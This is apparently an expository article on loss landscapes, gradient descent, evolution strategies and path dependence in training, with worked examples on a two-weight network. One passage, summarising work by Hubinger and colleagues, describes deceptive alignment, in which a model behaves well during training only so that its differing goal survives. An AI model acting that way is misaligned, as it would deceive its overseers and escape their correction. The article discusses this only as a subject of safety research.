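# Convergence and path dependence in gradient descent and evolutionary optimisation

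## Loss landscapes, gradient descent and evolutionary search

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function do a given job. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Evolutionary methods change the weights at random and build on the changes that score well. If the two methods, or two runs of one of them, reach equally low error, have they found the same solution?

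Error alone cannot show whether two training runs have reached the same region of the loss landscape. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a language model of about four billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to hit a target. They trained it once with evolution strategies, an evolutionary method, and once with GRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. The original model solved 20.5% of the test puzzles, the evolved one 75.1% and the gradient-trained one 74.5%. Despite the similar accuracy, the evolutionary run moved the weights 87 times as far from their original values as the GRPO run did. When the researchers averaged the two sets of weights in various proportions, the blended networks performed about as well as the two they came from, which suggests that both runs ended in the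 same region despite the distance between them.

### Loss and gradient

A network's d weights form a list θ. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does with those weights, usually the average of an error ℓᵢ(θ) over the n training examples. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each setting of the weights is the loss, and training is a search for low points on it. Writers on evolution prefer to use fitness or reward, where higher is better. Setting fitness equal to −L turns the loss landscape upside down and gives the fitness landscape.

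The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of d partial derivatives, one per weight, each giving the slope of the loss as that weight alone changes. Taken together they point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One step of gradient descent goes the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The step size η is the learning rate. The backpropagation algorithm computes all d slopes at once by applying the chain rule from the network's output back to its input, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network forwards. Theorists often let η shrink towards zero, so that the steps become a smooth path called the gradient flow.

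The exact gradient needs a pass over every training example, which is wasteful when there are millions. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch B of m examples at each step and uses the average slope over the batch:

θ ← θ − η · (1/m) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the examples i in B

If every example is equally likely to enter the batch, this estimate equals the true gradient on average, but any one batch gives a somewhat wrong direction. Two SGD runs that start from the same weights therefore follow different paths as soon as they see the data in a different order.

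### Three evolutionary methods

The simplest evolutionary method keeps one parent and tries one mutant at a time. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, define a generation as follows. Add to every weight an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which gives a mutant θ′. Compute its loss. Keep the mutant with probability

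min(1, exp(−β[L(θ′) − L(θ)]))

and otherwise go back to the parent. A mutant that is no worse than its parent always survives. A worse one survives with a probability that falls as the damage grows, and the constant β sets how quickly it falls. With β infinite, the method never accepts a rise in loss.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of networks and can combine two of them to make a new one. *The Basics*, a chapter of the neuroevolution textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, describes the cycle of scoring, selection, crossover, mutation and replacement. For example, the algorithm might score 100 networks and keep the best 20. To make a child, it picks two survivors, A and B, fills each position in the child's list of weights with A's or B's value with equal probability ("uniform crossover"), then adds a little random noise. Eighty such children and the 20 survivors form the next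 generation. Selection can also use small random tournaments instead of a cut-off, crossover can swap whole stretches of the list, and the children can replace the entire old population. A strict cut-off like the one in this example tends to make the population converge quickly, which reduces its diversity.

Crossover also changes how far the weights can move in a single generation. σ controls how far a mutation moves them. Under uniform crossover, the child takes about half of its weights from each parent, so before any mutation its distance from each parent is roughly 0.7 times the distance between the parents. If the parents are far apart, the child may land in a part of the landscape that no earlier member of the population has visited, and the loss there may be high.

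Evolution strategies (ES) go back to the 1960s, according to the overview *Evolution Strategies* by Hansen, Arnold and Auger, and usually draw their candidates from a normal distribution. In the older versions a group of parents produces a larger group of offspring, and the best become the next parents, chosen either from the offspring alone or from parents and offspring together. (The single parent with one mutant, at infinite β, is the smallest case of the second arrangement.) Work on large networks mostly uses a version in which no individual survives at all. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, set out one generation:

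1. Draw N random noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_N, each as long as the list of weights.
2. For each one, build a perturbed copy of the network with weights θ + σεₙ and record its reward Rₙ.
3. Subtract the mean of the N rewards from each and divide by their standard deviation, which gives normalised scores Zₙ.
4. Move the central weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ, where α is the learning rate.

The update moves the centre towards copies that score above the average and away from those that score below it. The algorithm then discards all N copies. Hoy and colleagues use the same update, as does *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), a later study of ES on language models. Some implementations replace the rewards with their ranks so that one extreme reward cannot dominate the sum. Under suitable conditions, the sum in step 4 estimates a gradient, although the algorithm computes no derivatives.

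### What information a step uses

The methods differ most in how much information about the landscape they use for each step. A gradient step on the largest model that Qiu and colleagues trained uses eight billion slopes, one for each weight. An SGD step uses just as many, each with some sampling error. Search with a single parent at infinite β uses only whether each generation's mutant is worse than the parent. A genetic algorithm with a cut-off uses which members of the population scored best, but not by how much. Evolution strategies use the size of every score, but there are only N scores per generation, and Qiu and colleagues set N to 30. Earlier ES work, on networks of a few million weights or fewer, had used populations of 10,000 or more.

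Surprisingly, ES works on such models with thirty numbers to the gradient's eight billion. This may be partly because few directions in weight space matter much to the task, so the useful information is far smaller than the number of weights. Evolutionary methods also need only a score, which can be as simple as "solved" or "not solved", whereas backpropagation needs a loss that it can differentiate through every stage from weights to score. (Reinforcement-learning methods such as GRPO avoid this requirement by differentiating the probability of the model's answers instead of the reward.) ES also spreads well over many computers. In the version that OpenAI published in 2017, as *The Basics* explains, each machine sends out only its fitness result, a single number, because the other machines can regenerate its noise from shared random numbers.

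A gradient describes the landscape only at the current point, whereas ES also samples it further away, typically at a distance of σ√d, where d is the number of weights. In the experiment of Hoy and colleagues, with σ = 0.0015 and about four billion weights, this distance was roughly 95. Their whole gradient-based run on Countdown covered a distance of 1.00. Each perturbed copy in the evolutionary run was therefore much further from the current network than the gradient-trained network ever got from its starting point.

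### Where a search can come to rest

A stationary point is a weight setting where the gradient is zero, and there the gradient-descent rule leaves the weights exactly where they are. Some stationary points are good places to stop and others are not, and telling them apart takes second derivatives. The Hessian H is the table of all of them, with ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ in row i and column j. For a short displacement δ away from a stationary point,

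L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

so the Hessian describes how the ground curves. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in which the curvature can be read off separately, and the eigenvalue that belongs to each is the curvature in that direction: positive where the ground bends upwards, negative where it bends downwards.

If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, where the loss is no higher than at nearby points. If all are negative, it is a local maximum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A local minimum is spurious if the loss is lower elsewhere in the landscape. The corresponding term for a fitness landscape is local optimum, a point that no small change improves.

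If the Hessian at a critical point has an eigenvalue of zero, its eigenvalues may not show whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give the example of the one-variable loss x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its minimum, x = 0. The second derivative of −x⁴/4 is also zero at x = 0, but there the point is a maximum. A saddle is called strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, and non-strict otherwise. The loss is lower at some points near a non-strict saddle, but the Hessian does not show this. The landscape around non-strict saddles is often so flat that training becomes very slow and may stop too early. The convergence theorems for gradient descent depend on the distinction between strict and non-strict saddles.

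In practice, directions of exactly zero curvature matter less than directions of very small curvature. The loss hardly changes along a flat direction, so a network's parameters can drift far along it without making the network noticeably better or worse.

A basin is a low-loss region in which loss also stays low along the straight line between any two solutions. The older mathematical term "basin of attraction" means the set of starting points from which a process ends at a given place. Runs that start in different basins of attraction, and so end at different points, can still end in the same low-loss region. The blending test of Hoy and colleagues concerns basins in the low-loss sense. They tried three mixtures on the line between the endpoints and measured accuracy instead of loss. Their result is good evidence against a wide ridge between the two networks, but the test could have missed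 a narrow one.

### The two-weight network

A network with only two weights, a and b, already has a saddle point, flat directions and infinitely many minima. It multiplies its input by a and multiplies the result by b, so an input of 1 produces the output ab. Let the target be 1. The loss is then

L = ½(ab − 1)²

*On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) opens with the same example. There is only one training point, so SGD and plain gradient descent are the same.

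The two slopes are ∂L/∂a = (ab − 1)b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 1)a. Both are zero exactly when ab = 1 or a = b = 0. On the curve ab = 1 the loss is zero, the lowest value a square can take, so every point on the curve is a global minimum. The curve is a hyperbola with two separate branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

The second derivatives of the loss are b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 2ab − 1. At the origin, the Hessian therefore has zeros on the diagonal and −1 in the other two entries. Its eigenvalues are −1 along (1, 1), where the weights change together, and +1 along (1, −1), where they change in opposite directions, so the origin is a strict saddle point. As a direct check, the loss falls from 0.5 at the origin to about 0.490 at (0.1, 0.1) and rises to about 0.510 at (0.1, −0.1).

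At a minimum, where ab = 1, the mixed derivative equals 1 and the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the flat direction (a, −b), which runs along the curve of minima. The other eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction (b, a), straight across the curve. A step of length 0.1 from (1, 1) raises the loss to about 0.011 across the curve, but only to about 0.00001 in the flat direction. The loss rises in the flat direction only because the curve bends away from the straight step.

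Some minima are steeper than others. The curvature across the curve is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1), although all three networks return their input unchanged.

Larger networks can also have continuous sets of minima, like the curve in this small case. Wendin and Altafini describe infinitely many global minima in deep linear networks, which can have any number of layers but lack the nonlinear steps that ordinary networks put between them. For networks in general, *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) lists as a common hypothesis that the global minima form a manifold (a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent).

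## What it means for two runs to reach the same endpoint

Suppose that one training run of the two-weight network ends at (1, 1) and another at (2, ½). Whether they have reached the same endpoint depends on what has to match, and there are at least seven candidates:

- the loss
- predictions on inputs like those in the training data
- predictions on other inputs
- internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in the hidden layers
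- the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the network gets from input to output
- the weights, after allowing for symmetries such as renumbering the hidden units
- the exact weights

### Which kinds of sameness imply which

Five of them form a chain:

same weights ⇒ same weights up to symmetry ⇒ same predictions on every input ⇒ same predictions on the training distribution ⇒ same loss

Identical weights also guarantee identical representations and mechanisms. None of the arrows holds in reverse, and the last one requires the loss to depend only on the network's outputs. If the objective also penalises large weights, (1, 1) scores better than (2, ½) even though their outputs agree.

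Two runs can reach the same loss but make different predictions. In the two-weight network, outputs of 0.5 and 1.5 both miss the target by 0.5, so both give a loss of 0.125. If the squared loss is zero, however, the runs must make the same predictions on the training data, because every output equals its target. Equal accuracy guarantees even less than equal loss, since two classifiers can each label 98% of images correctly and get different ones wrong.

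Two networks can agree on every training example and still disagree on other inputs. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives the example of a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another. It could sort them by colour or by shape, and either rule gets every training image right. If the colours are swapped, the two rules give opposite answers. Hubinger says that gradient descent consistently learns the colour rule here, so two runs would probably still agree after the swap, but we could not infer that from their training performance.

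Two networks can have the same function without having the same weights up to symmetry, depending on which symmetries are allowed. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) defines a functional symmetry as an invertible transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. Taken literally, this definition relates any two networks with the same function, because a transformation can swap their two weight settings and leave all others unchanged. "Up to symmetry" is therefore informative only with a fixed list of transformations. For the two-weight network, a natural list contains rescaling, (a, b) → (ca, b/c) for any nonzero c, and exchanging a with b. Rescaling alone connects every minimum on the curve ab = 1, but nothing on the list turns (3, 0) into (0, 0), although both networks output zero for every input.

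Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations, or different functions with the same hidden representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for linear networks with one hidden layer. Let the matrix W₁ map the input to the hidden layer and W₂ map the hidden layer to the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged because the two Qs cancel, but it can stretch or shear the hidden representations. This allows so much variation that Braun, Grant and Saxe could build a network that places items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden representations of those items trace the shape of an elephant. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ have the same hidden representations but can produce different outputs if their W₂ matrices differ. If a solution must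 also have the smallest possible sum of squared weights, its hidden representations can differ from those of other such solutions only by a rotation or reflection.

Mechanism is the hardest of the seven to compare. One program can add up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time while another calculates n(n + 1)/2, and their outputs will be identical. Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on how finely one describes the steps. The network (2, ½) doubles its input and then halves it, and (½, 2) does the reverse, but both multiply twice. Trained networks can also be alike in some respects and different in others. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that learned steadily with networks that learned suddenly after a long plateau (grokking). Both kinds learned the same features, but some of the steadily trained networks could be compressed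 five times as far as the grokked ones.

### Defining path dependence

To define path dependence, split a training run into a history and a final phase. The history, h, is everything up to some chosen moment: the starting weights, the data and their order, the objectives and the settings. The final phase is the rest of the run, and it has the same architecture, data, objective, algorithm and length in every run under comparison. Since the final phase may involve random choices, each history leads to a probability distribution over endpoints. Now choose one sense of sameness and a measurement y that goes with it, such as the loss, the answers to a set of questions or the list of weights. Training is path dependent in that sense, over a given set of histories, if

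P(y | h₁) ≠ P(y | h₂)

for at least two histories h₁ and h₂ in the set. History can only influence the final phase through what it hands over, namely the weights and any running averages that the optimiser keeps.

Randomness between runs is the spread of endpoints among runs with the same history. Endpoints can vary widely without path dependence, as long as their distribution is the same for every history. A random event early in a run can also count as history. One can test whether it mattered by saving the network just after the event and repeating the rest of the run several times.

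Sensitivity to small perturbations concerns how large a change in the history has to be before it matters. Gradient flow is extremely sensitive near a line that leads into the saddle point at the origin. The starts (1, −0.99) and (1, −1.01) lie on either side of this line and end near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), respectively. Elsewhere in the same landscape, a small change in the start causes only a small change in the endpoint, though starts that are far apart still end far apart. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006), an essay on how the past shapes institutions, makes a similar distinction. It treats sensitivity to initial conditions as a property of deterministic systems, whereas under path dependence early random events change the probabilities of later outcomes without determining them.

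Having many minima makes path dependence possible but does not guarantee it. If a method always kept moving along the curve of minima until it reached (1, 1), the endpoint would not depend on the starting point.

Page also distinguishes outcome-dependent processes, in which what happens in one period depends on the past, from equilibrium-dependent ones, in which the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on the past. A network can therefore show the effects of its history when training stops and still lose them if training continues. Page reserves "path dependence" for cases where the order of past events matters, and uses "phat dependence" when it matters which events occurred but not in what order. The definition above covers both.

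### Testing for it

Researchers can apply this definition by preparing networks with two or more different histories, then running the same final phase several times from each, with different random seeds. They then compare the average difference between endpoints whose histories differ with the average difference between endpoints that share a history. If the first is clearly larger, the history had an effect. If they are about equal, chance is enough to explain why the endpoints differ.

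Biologists already run evolution several times from each of several starting points. Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, began with six strains of the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* that had adapted to one antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, in different conditions. They grew three populations from each strain in rising doses of a second antibiotic, ceftazidime. They used differences between strains to measure the effect of history, differences between populations of the same strain to measure chance, and the overall rise in resistance to measure selection. After three days at a low dose, history accounted for 61.7% of the variation in resistance to ceftazidime, the trait under selection, and chance for 7.6%. By day 12, when the dose relative to each strain's initial resistance was eight times higher, history's share had fallen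 to 31.4%. But history's effect stayed large in a trait that was not under selection. When they repeated the experiment with a third drug, history still explained 75% of the variation in resistance to ciprofloxacin, which the bacteria no longer encountered.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) reports a similar experiment on small image classifiers. The two networks in each pair started from the same weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then trained on all ten digits with the same batches in the same order. Within 10,000 steps, 16 of the 20 pairs had reached the point where both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. When a pair first met this standard, its networks still disagreed on about 3% of test images, on average. In a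 longer experiment with five pairs, the disagreement was still 2.9% after 50,000 steps, and the internal representations differed too.

Because the final phase was identical within each pair, the disagreement must come from earlier training. But Mutlu does not report how much two networks disagree when they learned the digits in the same order and only the early batches differed. If that figure were also 3%, that order would matter no more than any trivial change early in training.

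Experiments that change a training setting partway through have given mixed results. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports an effect of history in direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Runs that took 200 steps with a coefficient called β at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored lower on logic than runs that took only 200 steps at 0.01 (−0.12 against +0.29, averaged over five seeds). However, the lower-scoring runs also trained for twice as long, which may explain the drop, and there were no runs of 400 steps at 0.01 to check this. In *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025), by contrast, networks that switched halfway to a new loss coefficient soon followed the same course as networks that had used it from the start. The paper concludes that training was not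 path dependent, although the networks' histories differed only in that one coefficient.

### What the two-weight network remembers

In the two-weight network it is possible to calculate exactly what survives of the history. Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a

and therefore

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a(1 − ab)b − 2b(1 − ab)a = 0

The quantity a² − b², often called the imbalance, stays constant throughout training. Training ends with ab = 1, and the two conditions together determine both weights up to a common sign. A run that starts at (2, 0.1) has an imbalance of 4 − 0.01 = 3.99. Setting b = 1/a gives a² − 1/a² = 3.99, so the run ends near (2.06, 0.49). By the same calculation, a run that starts at (0.1, 2) ends near (0.49, 2.06).

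The two endpoints are about 2.2 apart. Gradient flow is deterministic, so runs with the same history reach different endpoints only if their starting weights differ. Varying each starting weight by up to 0.01 moves the endpoint by only about 0.01, so the exact weights are strongly path dependent by the test above. The function the networks compute is not path dependent, because both return their input unchanged. The weights are not path dependent either if endpoints related by symmetry count as the same, since exchanging a and b turns one endpoint into the other.

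Gradient flow conserves the imbalance because the gradient is always perpendicular to (a, −b), the direction in which rescaling moves the weights. Larger linear networks have similar conservation laws. If the output is UVᵀx, with matrices U and V in place of a and b, every entry of UᵀU − VᵀV keeps its starting value. But not every symmetry gives a conserved quantity. For two-by-two matrices, Nguyen and Montúfar count four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities.

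Actual gradient descent takes finite steps, which gradually reduce the imbalance. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, show that each step at learning rate η multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². From (2, 0.1) with η = 0.1, the imbalance falls only from 3.99 to about 3.95, and the run ends near (2.05, 0.49). With η = 0.4, it falls to about 3.33, and the run ends near (1.90, 0.53). The reduction stops once ab reaches 1, so the endpoint still depends on the start at either learning rate.

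A penalty on large weights eventually removes the effect of the starting point. Adding (μ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss makes the imbalance decay as e^(−2μt) under gradient flow. With μ = 0.01, the imbalance halves about every 35 units of training time, and runs from both starts approach the same point, near (0.995, 0.995). The squared error gets close to zero within the first five units, when about 90% of the imbalance remains. Stopping when the error levels off would therefore show path dependence, but almost none would remain after several hundred units. In Page's terms, the outcome depends on history but the equilibrium does not.

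### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022) uses the term more broadly, for how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. Their definition includes differences between random seeds and between slightly different setups. They are interested in AI safety, where it would be useful to know during training what the finished model will be like.

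Path dependence in training has two extremes. At maximum path dependence, the circuits (groups of units that together do a particular job) that a network learns early vary from run to run and stay in use until the end. At minimum path dependence, training often replaces early circuits with better ones, and every run reaches much the same result.

Suppose researchers can tell whether a half-trained model answers questions honestly, but the finished model will be too capable for their method to work. If path dependence is high, the early result has a good chance of still holding at the end, and early corrections may also last. However, another laboratory using a slightly different procedure may get a different model. If path dependence is low, a late reorganisation could change whatever the check found, but other finished runs are a good guide to how this one will turn out.

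This contrast combines the questions of how well the half-trained model predicts the finished one and how well another finished run predicts it. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the various aspects of path dependence are correlated, but they leave open whether one kind of prediction gets worse as the other gets better. This need not happen, since both predictions would be good if every run settled early on the same solution. In the two-weight network, how well another run predicts the finished model depends on whether we compare weights or functions. Halfway through training, the imbalance already fixes the size of the final weights. A run from a different start would get that size wrong but predict the final function perfectly.

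Hubinger's talk is about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a different goal from the intended one and behaves well during training only so that training will leave it intact. During training, such a model behaves exactly like one that has the intended goals, so the training loss cannot favour either. Which one training produces depends on the tendencies of the training process. Hubinger treats high and low path dependence separately because they call for different kinds of argument. If path dependence is high, one has to follow the possible routes to each type of model and ask how many steps each route takes and how much each step improves performance. If it is low, the route hardly matters, and one can compare the finished models directly, for example by asking which is simpler.

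As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites runs that fine-tuned the language model BERT on the same data but generalised very differently. This shows randomness between runs, but it is evidence of path dependence in the stricter sense only if early events, rather than the last few steps, determined how each run generalised. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, where networks go through a long period of poor solutions and still arrive at the exact algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence and accepts that the high and low cases do not cover every possibility.

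In the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one reader bets that most current architectures have almost no path dependence, because training results replicate so well. Another replies that replication cannot show this. Even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same attractor, a simple early nudge might still send training somewhere else. Singling out one outcome in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 bits of information, which an ordinary change of settings could supply. As an example, the second reader describes a small network trained on toy data for about 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights. For at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed, the network's decision boundary remained different from the one it learned without any penalty. The argument about replication does not depend on this informal demonstration.

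The two-weight network behaves this way. If both starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.01, gradient flow almost always ends within 0.001 of (1, 1) or (−1, −1). No realistic number of random starts would produce the endpoint (2.06, 0.49). Yet moving the weights to (2, 0.1) at the beginning leads to that endpoint, and further training does not undo the move.

The first reader accepts that such a nudge would probably work but doesn't call it path dependence, because the route makes no difference to runs of the normal procedure. The readers disagree about which histories to include in the set. Someone who wants to know what an unmodified procedure will produce should compare random starts. Someone who hopes to steer a model early on, or worries that an accident might steer it, has to include nudges, because agreement between random seeds is little evidence of what a nudge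 would do.

A third commenter doubts that one answer covers all of machine learning and expects some training processes to be highly path dependent and others not. One of the post's authors agrees, and adds that choosing the process then becomes a way to intervene. The two-weight network supports this view, since setting μ to 0.01 instead of zero makes the effect of history temporary. The commenter also points out that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high, because a single lasting difference between two models shows that history mattered, while showing that it didn't would mean checking that they agree on practically every input.

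## Saddle points and local minima in gradient descent

A run of gradient descent on a fixed loss might stall at a saddle point or settle in a local minimum that is not global. Mathematicians have proved many results about when each happens, but real networks satisfy only some of the assumptions in these proofs.

### The gradient becomes small

The weakest guarantee needs two premises about the loss. It must have a lower bound, L\*, and its gradient must not change too abruptly: for some constant ℓ, moving the weights by a distance s changes the gradient by at most ℓs. If the learning rate η is at most 1/ℓ, the slope along a step cannot change sign before the step ends. Every step then lowers the loss by at least

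(η/2)‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, prove this "descent lemma" in two lines. The loss can fall by no more than L(θ₀) − L\* in total, so the gradient cannot stay large for long. With η = 1/ℓ, at least one of the first

2ℓ(L(θ₀) − L\*)/ε²

steps (rounded up) must start from a point where the gradient is no longer than ε. (Jin and colleagues print the bound without the 2, but their lemma gives it.) The number of weights does not appear in the formula. SGD has a similar guarantee with a smaller learning rate, but the noise in its gradients raises the number of steps from the order of 1/ε² to the order of 1/ε⁴.

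The gradient can become small far from a minimum. If the two-weight network starts at (1, −1), its weights stay equal and opposite. With η = 0.1, each step multiplies both by 1 − 0.1(1 + a²), which is 0.8 at first and approaches 0.9. The gradient shrinks to zero, but the loss falls only from 2 to 0.5 because the weights converge to the saddle point at the origin.

### Random starts avoid strict saddles

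*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) shows that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. The result assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives and the same limit ℓ on how fast its gradient changes, and that the learning rate is fixed and below 1/ℓ. It also assumes that the start comes from a distribution that gives zero probability to any set of zero volume, such as a line in the plane.

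The proof treats one step as a map, g(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). Near a stationary point, g multiplies a small displacement along each Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. At a strict saddle at least one λ is negative, so g stretches displacements in that direction. The stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems then shows that the points from which a run never leaves the saddle's neighbourhood lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and so have zero volume.

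A run could still start far from this surface and land on it later. Lee and colleagues trace the surface backwards to show that such starting points have zero volume. Since η is below 1/ℓ, g has a smooth inverse, so the set of points that reach the surface in any given number of steps has zero volume. There are countably many of these sets, so together they also have zero volume. In the two-weight network under gradient flow, the full set of starting points that lead to the saddle is the line b = −a.

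Reaching a local minimum requires more than avoiding one saddle. Every saddle must be strict, there must be at most countably many of them, and the run must converge instead of drifting off to infinity. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, removed the restriction to countably many saddles. They also showed that the limit ℓ need not hold everywhere, provided that the runs stay inside a convex region, as *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017) explains. This matters for the two-weight network because its curvature grows without bound as the weights grow. At small learning rates, every run that starts inside a suitable rectangle with sides along (1, 1) and (1, −1) stays there.

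Without strictness, gradient descent from a random start can converge to a stationary point that is not a minimum. The one-variable loss x³ has such a point at zero, where its second derivative is also zero. With a small learning rate, every run that starts a little to the right of zero moves slowly towards it and never passes it. These starting points form a whole interval, which random initialisation can easily hit.

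### Escape can take a long time

The result of Lee and colleagues does not limit how long a run can stay near a saddle. If the two-weight network starts at (1, −1 + δ), where δ is a small push, the difference a − b shrinks as before, while the sum a + b grows roughly in proportion to eᵗ near the saddle. Under gradient flow, the output ab reaches 0.5 after about ln(1/δ) + 0.35 units of training time, which is about 5 units for a push of 0.01 and 14 for a push of one millionth. With an equal push in the opposite direction, the run takes just as long but leads to the negative branch.

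These delays are short because they grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but a series of saddles can make them much longer. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth loss over d variables in which every run must pass d saddles in sequence. While the run is near one saddle, the coordinate along which it must escape the next shrinks exponentially. The next delay is proportional to the logarithm of that coordinate's reciprocal, so it is a constant multiple κ > 1 of the last. If κ were 2, the delay at the eleventh saddle would be about a thousand times the delay at the first. From a uniformly random start in a cube, gradient descent stays away from every local minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d.

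Du and colleagues also give two simpler examples, which they dismiss as unnatural because the run must start either in an extremely thin band around the saddle's incoming line or extremely far away. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, argues that escape can take exponential time with only two variables, even from a reasonable starting point. Both papers show that landscapes with slow escape exist, which rules out a general guarantee of fast escape but is not evidence that neural networks have such landscapes.

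### Added noise makes escape fast

Adding a small random displacement when the gradient is small removes the exponential delay. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analyse a method that runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient becomes small, then adds a random displacement of length at most r, unless it has done so recently. They also assume that the Hessian changes at a limited rate, ρ. With high probability, the method finds a point where the gradient has length at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), so no direction curves down appreciably. The number of steps is again of order 1/ε², multiplied by about the fourth power of the logarithm of d. Squaring the number of weights multiplies the bound by at most 16. The best earlier bounds for gradient methods grew at least as fast as d³.

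The proof again relies on the set of bad starting points being thin. If two runs start near the saddle and differ only by a small distance ω along an escape direction, the gap between them grows exponentially, so they cannot both stay close to the saddle. The band of starting points that remain stuck must therefore be thinner than ω, and a random displacement will probably miss it. A companion lemma shows that gradient descent cannot travel far without lowering the loss, so a run that escapes also reduces the loss. In the two-weight network, a displacement drawn uniformly from a disc of radius r around the origin lands within r/1000 of the line b = −a about once in 800 attempts. Even a displacement that lands r/1000 from the line delays escape by only about 7 units.

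SGD does not automatically get this benefit, because its noise need not point in a useful direction. Suppose the two-weight network has many training examples with different inputs x and targets y. The gradient for each example is (abx − y)x times (b, a), and on the line b = −a this vector points along the line. If SGD starts on the line, it therefore never leaves, however noisy its batches are. Lee and colleagues note that random sampling often doesn't provide enough variation in every direction. Jin and colleagues (2019) add separate noise to each SGD step and prove that this version escapes saddle points quickly. If the gradient for each example is smooth, this version needs about as many steps as plain SGD needs to find a small gradient. Otherwise the bound on the number of steps is d times larger.

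### Are most stationary points saddles?

If gradient descent gets past saddles, it can still converge to a spurious minimum. In the 1990s researchers often blamed these minima for failed training. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued instead that in high dimensions almost every stationary point with a high loss is a saddle. If each Hessian eigenvalue were independently positive or negative with equal probability, a stationary point of a loss function with 100 weights would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being a minimum.

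The actual argument uses random Gaussian functions, whose eigenvalues are not independent. Physicists had shown that for such functions the loss at a stationary point nearly determines the share of directions that curve down, and that this share rises with the loss. Minima, where the share is zero, therefore have losses close to the global minimum. Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They found stationary points with Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as well as minima. As predicted, the share of directions that curve down rose with the loss. The eigenvalues did not follow the predicted distribution exactly, and many were near zero, so the stationary points lay on plateaus. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026), which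 counts saddle points exactly in a simple model of unsupervised learning, also finds them abundant.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive this picture from the structure of a network. They used ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Each active path through such a network contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it, and the network's output is the sum of these contributions. Under several simplifying assumptions, the loss takes the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physicist's model of a disordered magnet. In that model, the lowest stationary points lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band falls exponentially with the size of the network.

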